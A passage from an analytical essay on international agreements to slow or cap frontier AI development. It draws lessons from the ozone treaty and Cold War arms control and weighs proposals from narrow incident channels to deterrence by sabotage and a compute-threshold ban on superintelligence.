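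| Cheating that leaves traces in the air | Missing |

Delaying all of Anthropic's profits by a year would cost its shareholders nearly $160 billion by the earlier estimate, about thirty times the total governments have pledged to the ozone fund. A similar fund for AI could not compensate the leading companies for slowing down, but it could still pay for safety testing in poorer countries or give them access to models.

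The lack of a substitute for powerful models may matter even more. A refrigerator works as well with a safer gas, but a weaker model can't do everything a stronger one can. The closest counterpart to DuPont might be a chipmaker that could sell monitored chips to every member of an agreement. It would gain from strict verification, but its customers would still want to train larger models.

The lack of a clear scientific consensus on AI is less of an obstacle to coordination than it seems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the ozone treaty's success partly to such a consensus, but DeSombre points out that when the ozone talks began, nobody had yet observed the chemicals in question destroying the ozone layer. Governments started with a 1985 convention that required only research and unspecified "appropriate" measures, and added firm limits two years later.

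### Cold War arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union had different values and systems of government, and neither would have paid the other's costs. But in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Each side watched the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide weapons from them. A satellite can photograph a closed country as easily as an open one, so the United States could count Soviet launchers without relying on Soviet journalists or inspectors.

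The freeze let the Soviet Union keep 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The Americans accepted this because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. But Congress asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Terms that balance different kinds of forces can be hard to defend to voters, who see only that the other side got a larger number.

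Satellites could reveal only treaty violations that were visible from above. In 1983 they found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow admitted the breach six years later and took the radar down. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly built a huge programme to make them. Western governments learned its full scale only after a leading scientist defected in 1989. AI training is closer to the biological weapons case, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

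Arms control handled the difference between an open and a closed society better than it handled the incentive to compete. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides kept adding them. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

### Starting with a narrow danger

The least demanding proposals address only one danger that every party fears, and leave out the rest of the parties' rivalry. This works well when the parties have different values, because they do not have to agree on why the danger matters. The United States and China have tried this approach with their statement on nuclear weapons and their channel for AI incidents, though they have not yet said when they would use the channel.

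Other fields have more precise rules. The World Health Organization requires governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the nuclear industry grades accidents on a common scale. Mengesha recommends both as models for AI. Even with a deadline, officials may withhold information if they fear blame. In January 2020, Chinese authorities held back the genome of the Covid-19 virus for more than a week after laboratories had decoded it, the Associated Press later found.

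The main objection to narrow agreements is that they do not slow the race to build AI. Two countries could report every accident to each other and still build dangerous systems as fast as possible. Supporters reply that small agreements grow, as the ozone convention did, but not all of them do. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was meant to lead to a full ban, but governments did not adopt one until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

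A staged agreement tries to ensure this growth by fixing the later steps in advance. The steps can also be conditional, so no party has to act until the others do. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. A similar clause would remove the worst result in the assurance game, where one side holds back alone. It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party could let the agreement take effect and then cheat.

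An AI agreement's condition for entry into force would have to name both the United States and China. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group tracked, and China 15 per cent. If the condition only required members to hold two thirds of computing power, the United States could bring the agreement into force alone.

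Companies have tried conditional commitments in their safety frameworks, with mixed results. According to Mengesha, they resist fixed triggers because vagueness gives managers room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors, and because a trigger that goes off too often loses credibility. In the registry Mengesha proposes, an independent panel would choose which emergencies are covered, which would limit companies' influence over the registry.

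### A small group or the main rivals?

Governments can start with allies and add others later, or include their main rival from the start. A small group of similar states can usually write more detailed rules, and it avoids disputes over values by leaving out states with different ones. An agreement between rivals takes longer to negotiate but covers the party each side fears most.

Small groups of governments have had some effect on AI. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. The restrictions made it harder for China to produce advanced chips, but its best models still trail American ones by only months. In November 2024 nine governments and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of models but can't require companies to do anything.

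Neither kind of group has yet tried to limit the size of training runs, so we can compare the two strategies only in a hypothetical case. Suppose the United States and its allies cap the computing power that anyone may use to train one model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that progress would continue because data and algorithms would keep improving. Suppose also that the cap halves the members' rate of progress and that China starts seven months behind, the gap Finke uses.

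| China's speed compared with today | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 months |
| 75% | 28 months |
| 60% | 70 months |
| 50% or less | Never |

The allies could try to slow China by withholding more chips. But China reached its present speed under export controls, so the allies would need new measures that halved that speed again. Otherwise they would have to lift the cap or accept second place.

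Finke instead imagines a cap that China and NATO members sign together. The two strategies leave out different states, and those states have different reasons for not joining.

| | United States and its allies | NATO and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is left out | China, and probably India and the Gulf states | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Gulf states |
| What they gain by staying out | China could take the lead; others could host training that members forbid | Business from developers who want larger runs, and eventually perhaps a lead |
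| What might bring them in | For China, an equal say and proof that Americans comply | Access to chips and models, and trade limits on those who refuse |

The second group leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea, which makes much of their memory. Taiwan can't join UN treaties, but it followed the Montreal Protocol's ozone rules anyway, partly to protect its trade. An AI agreement could copy the protocol's clause that let non-members trade with members if they complied.

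Limits on trade with non-members should work well on smaller states. Suppose a state could gain 5 by hosting training runs that members forbid, and its trade in chips and AI services is worth 8. If members account for half of that trade, the state gets 5 + 4 = 9 by staying out and 8 by joining, so it stays out. If members account for 90 per cent, it gets only 5.8 by staying out, so it joins. But if overtaking the United States were worth 20 to China, China would stay out of a small group even if it lost all its trade, worth 8.

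China would therefore need a different offer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states will accept a pause over a smaller feared loss when the winner of the race takes less. A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could make China more willing to pause, if China believed it. But the winner would have to keep that promise when it no longer needed China's cooperation.

Including China early would also leave more time to bring in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, whereas a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. On these figures, two rivals who agreed would have much longer to bring in everyone else than a group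 of allies would have to bring in China. But this helps only if the rivals can agree, and at present neither government wants a cap.

### Several institutions instead of one

Governments could also divide the work among bodies with different members. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that combine features of the UN's aviation agency, its climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. One body might assess risks, another set technical standards and a third carry out inspections. A country that rejected inspections could still share research, and companies and open-source developers could join standards bodies even though treaties seldom give them a formal role.

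The disadvantage is that actors can choose the institutions with the weakest requirements. If a strict body covers cautious developers and a lenient one covers the rest, the most dangerous project may face only the lenient rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a warning by Maas and Villalobos that separate treaties on each issue could fragment the law. They recommend a framework convention, in which governments first agree on broad aims and an institution, then add specific protocols. This would keep the agreements connected, but states could still decline the protocols they disliked.

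AI governance already works largely through overlapping institutions. The G7 has a voluntary code for developers, the UN has a scientific panel, and the Council of Europe has a convention on AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found that international work had concentrated on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. That is still mostly true, and no international body can stop a training run. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to models on the European market and exempts military systems.

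### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that can't agree on limits might enforce them by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It would start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, move to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, neither state would make such a bid. To reduce the danger of war, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see more of what happens inside them.

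This arrangement needs no shared values and little trust, so it could work between a democracy and an autocracy. But open societies would be more exposed than closed ones, because a commercial data centre in Texas is easier to identify as a target than a secret military project in China. Companies would also become targets in a conflict between governments without having a say in it.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites isn't credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of them without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which an attack would be justified, so each government would watch the other anxiously and might strike by mistake.

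A simple calculation supports the worry about mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies judge each project correctly 90 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 projects, they would identify 45 of the 50 real bids but also raise 95 false alarms, so about two thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race creates these dangers, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had a theory of it. They think attackers could exploit poor security and fragile supply chains without destroying every site. They say sabotage would be justified when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. For less obvious cases, they argue that vague threats can still deter. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack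 would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid.

That comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a government would have to infer from secret and incomplete evidence that AI was doing research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inspections and other verification to reduce this uncertainty. These measures require cooperation, so the more the threat depends on them, the more it shares the problems of an ordinary agreement.

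Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also monitor the other's projects closely and make its own systems hard to disable. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, which would give governments time to adjust. The rapid progress METR measured in 2026 makes that assumption less reliable, though fast progress on software tasks does not necessarily bring a sudden military advantage.

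No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it, and Iran was less able to retaliate than China would be.

### A ban on building superintelligence

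The most ambitious proposal is from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who consider superintelligence a serious threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would at first be the only members of its executive council. Other states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and would face export controls and sanctions if they refused. If those measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

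| Computing power used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum of 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach that maximum.

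The limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well as large training runs, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

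The Chinese and American systems of government would affect how each country could restrict AI research. Beijing could probably forbid a line of research by order, while an American ban on publishing algorithms would face a challenge under the constitutional right to free speech. In 2000 a US appeals court held that this right protects computer source code. The United States does restrict nuclear research, but far more people work on AI, and many of them publish their results.

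Critics also fear that governments would use the monitoring to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that a private company or government with its own superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. That answer depends on how likely superintelligence is without the ban, so people who think it is far off will find the monitoring harder to justify.

The strongest objection is that the United States and China, the two essential members, don't want the agreement, and verification alone wouldn't change that. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should create it once leaders understand the danger, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Both governments have taken a few such steps, but neither has committed to the later stages.

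The coalition would also have to agree on when to lift the ban. Finke found that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

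A leader and a laggard might still disagree about when to lift the ban, since the leader would want to resume while it was ahead and the laggard would prefer to wait until it had caught up. The ozone treaty's voting rule could help. If lifting the ban required a majority in each bloc, neither could outvote the other, and the more cautious one would decide how long the ban lasted. The other could then accept the delay or use its right to leave.
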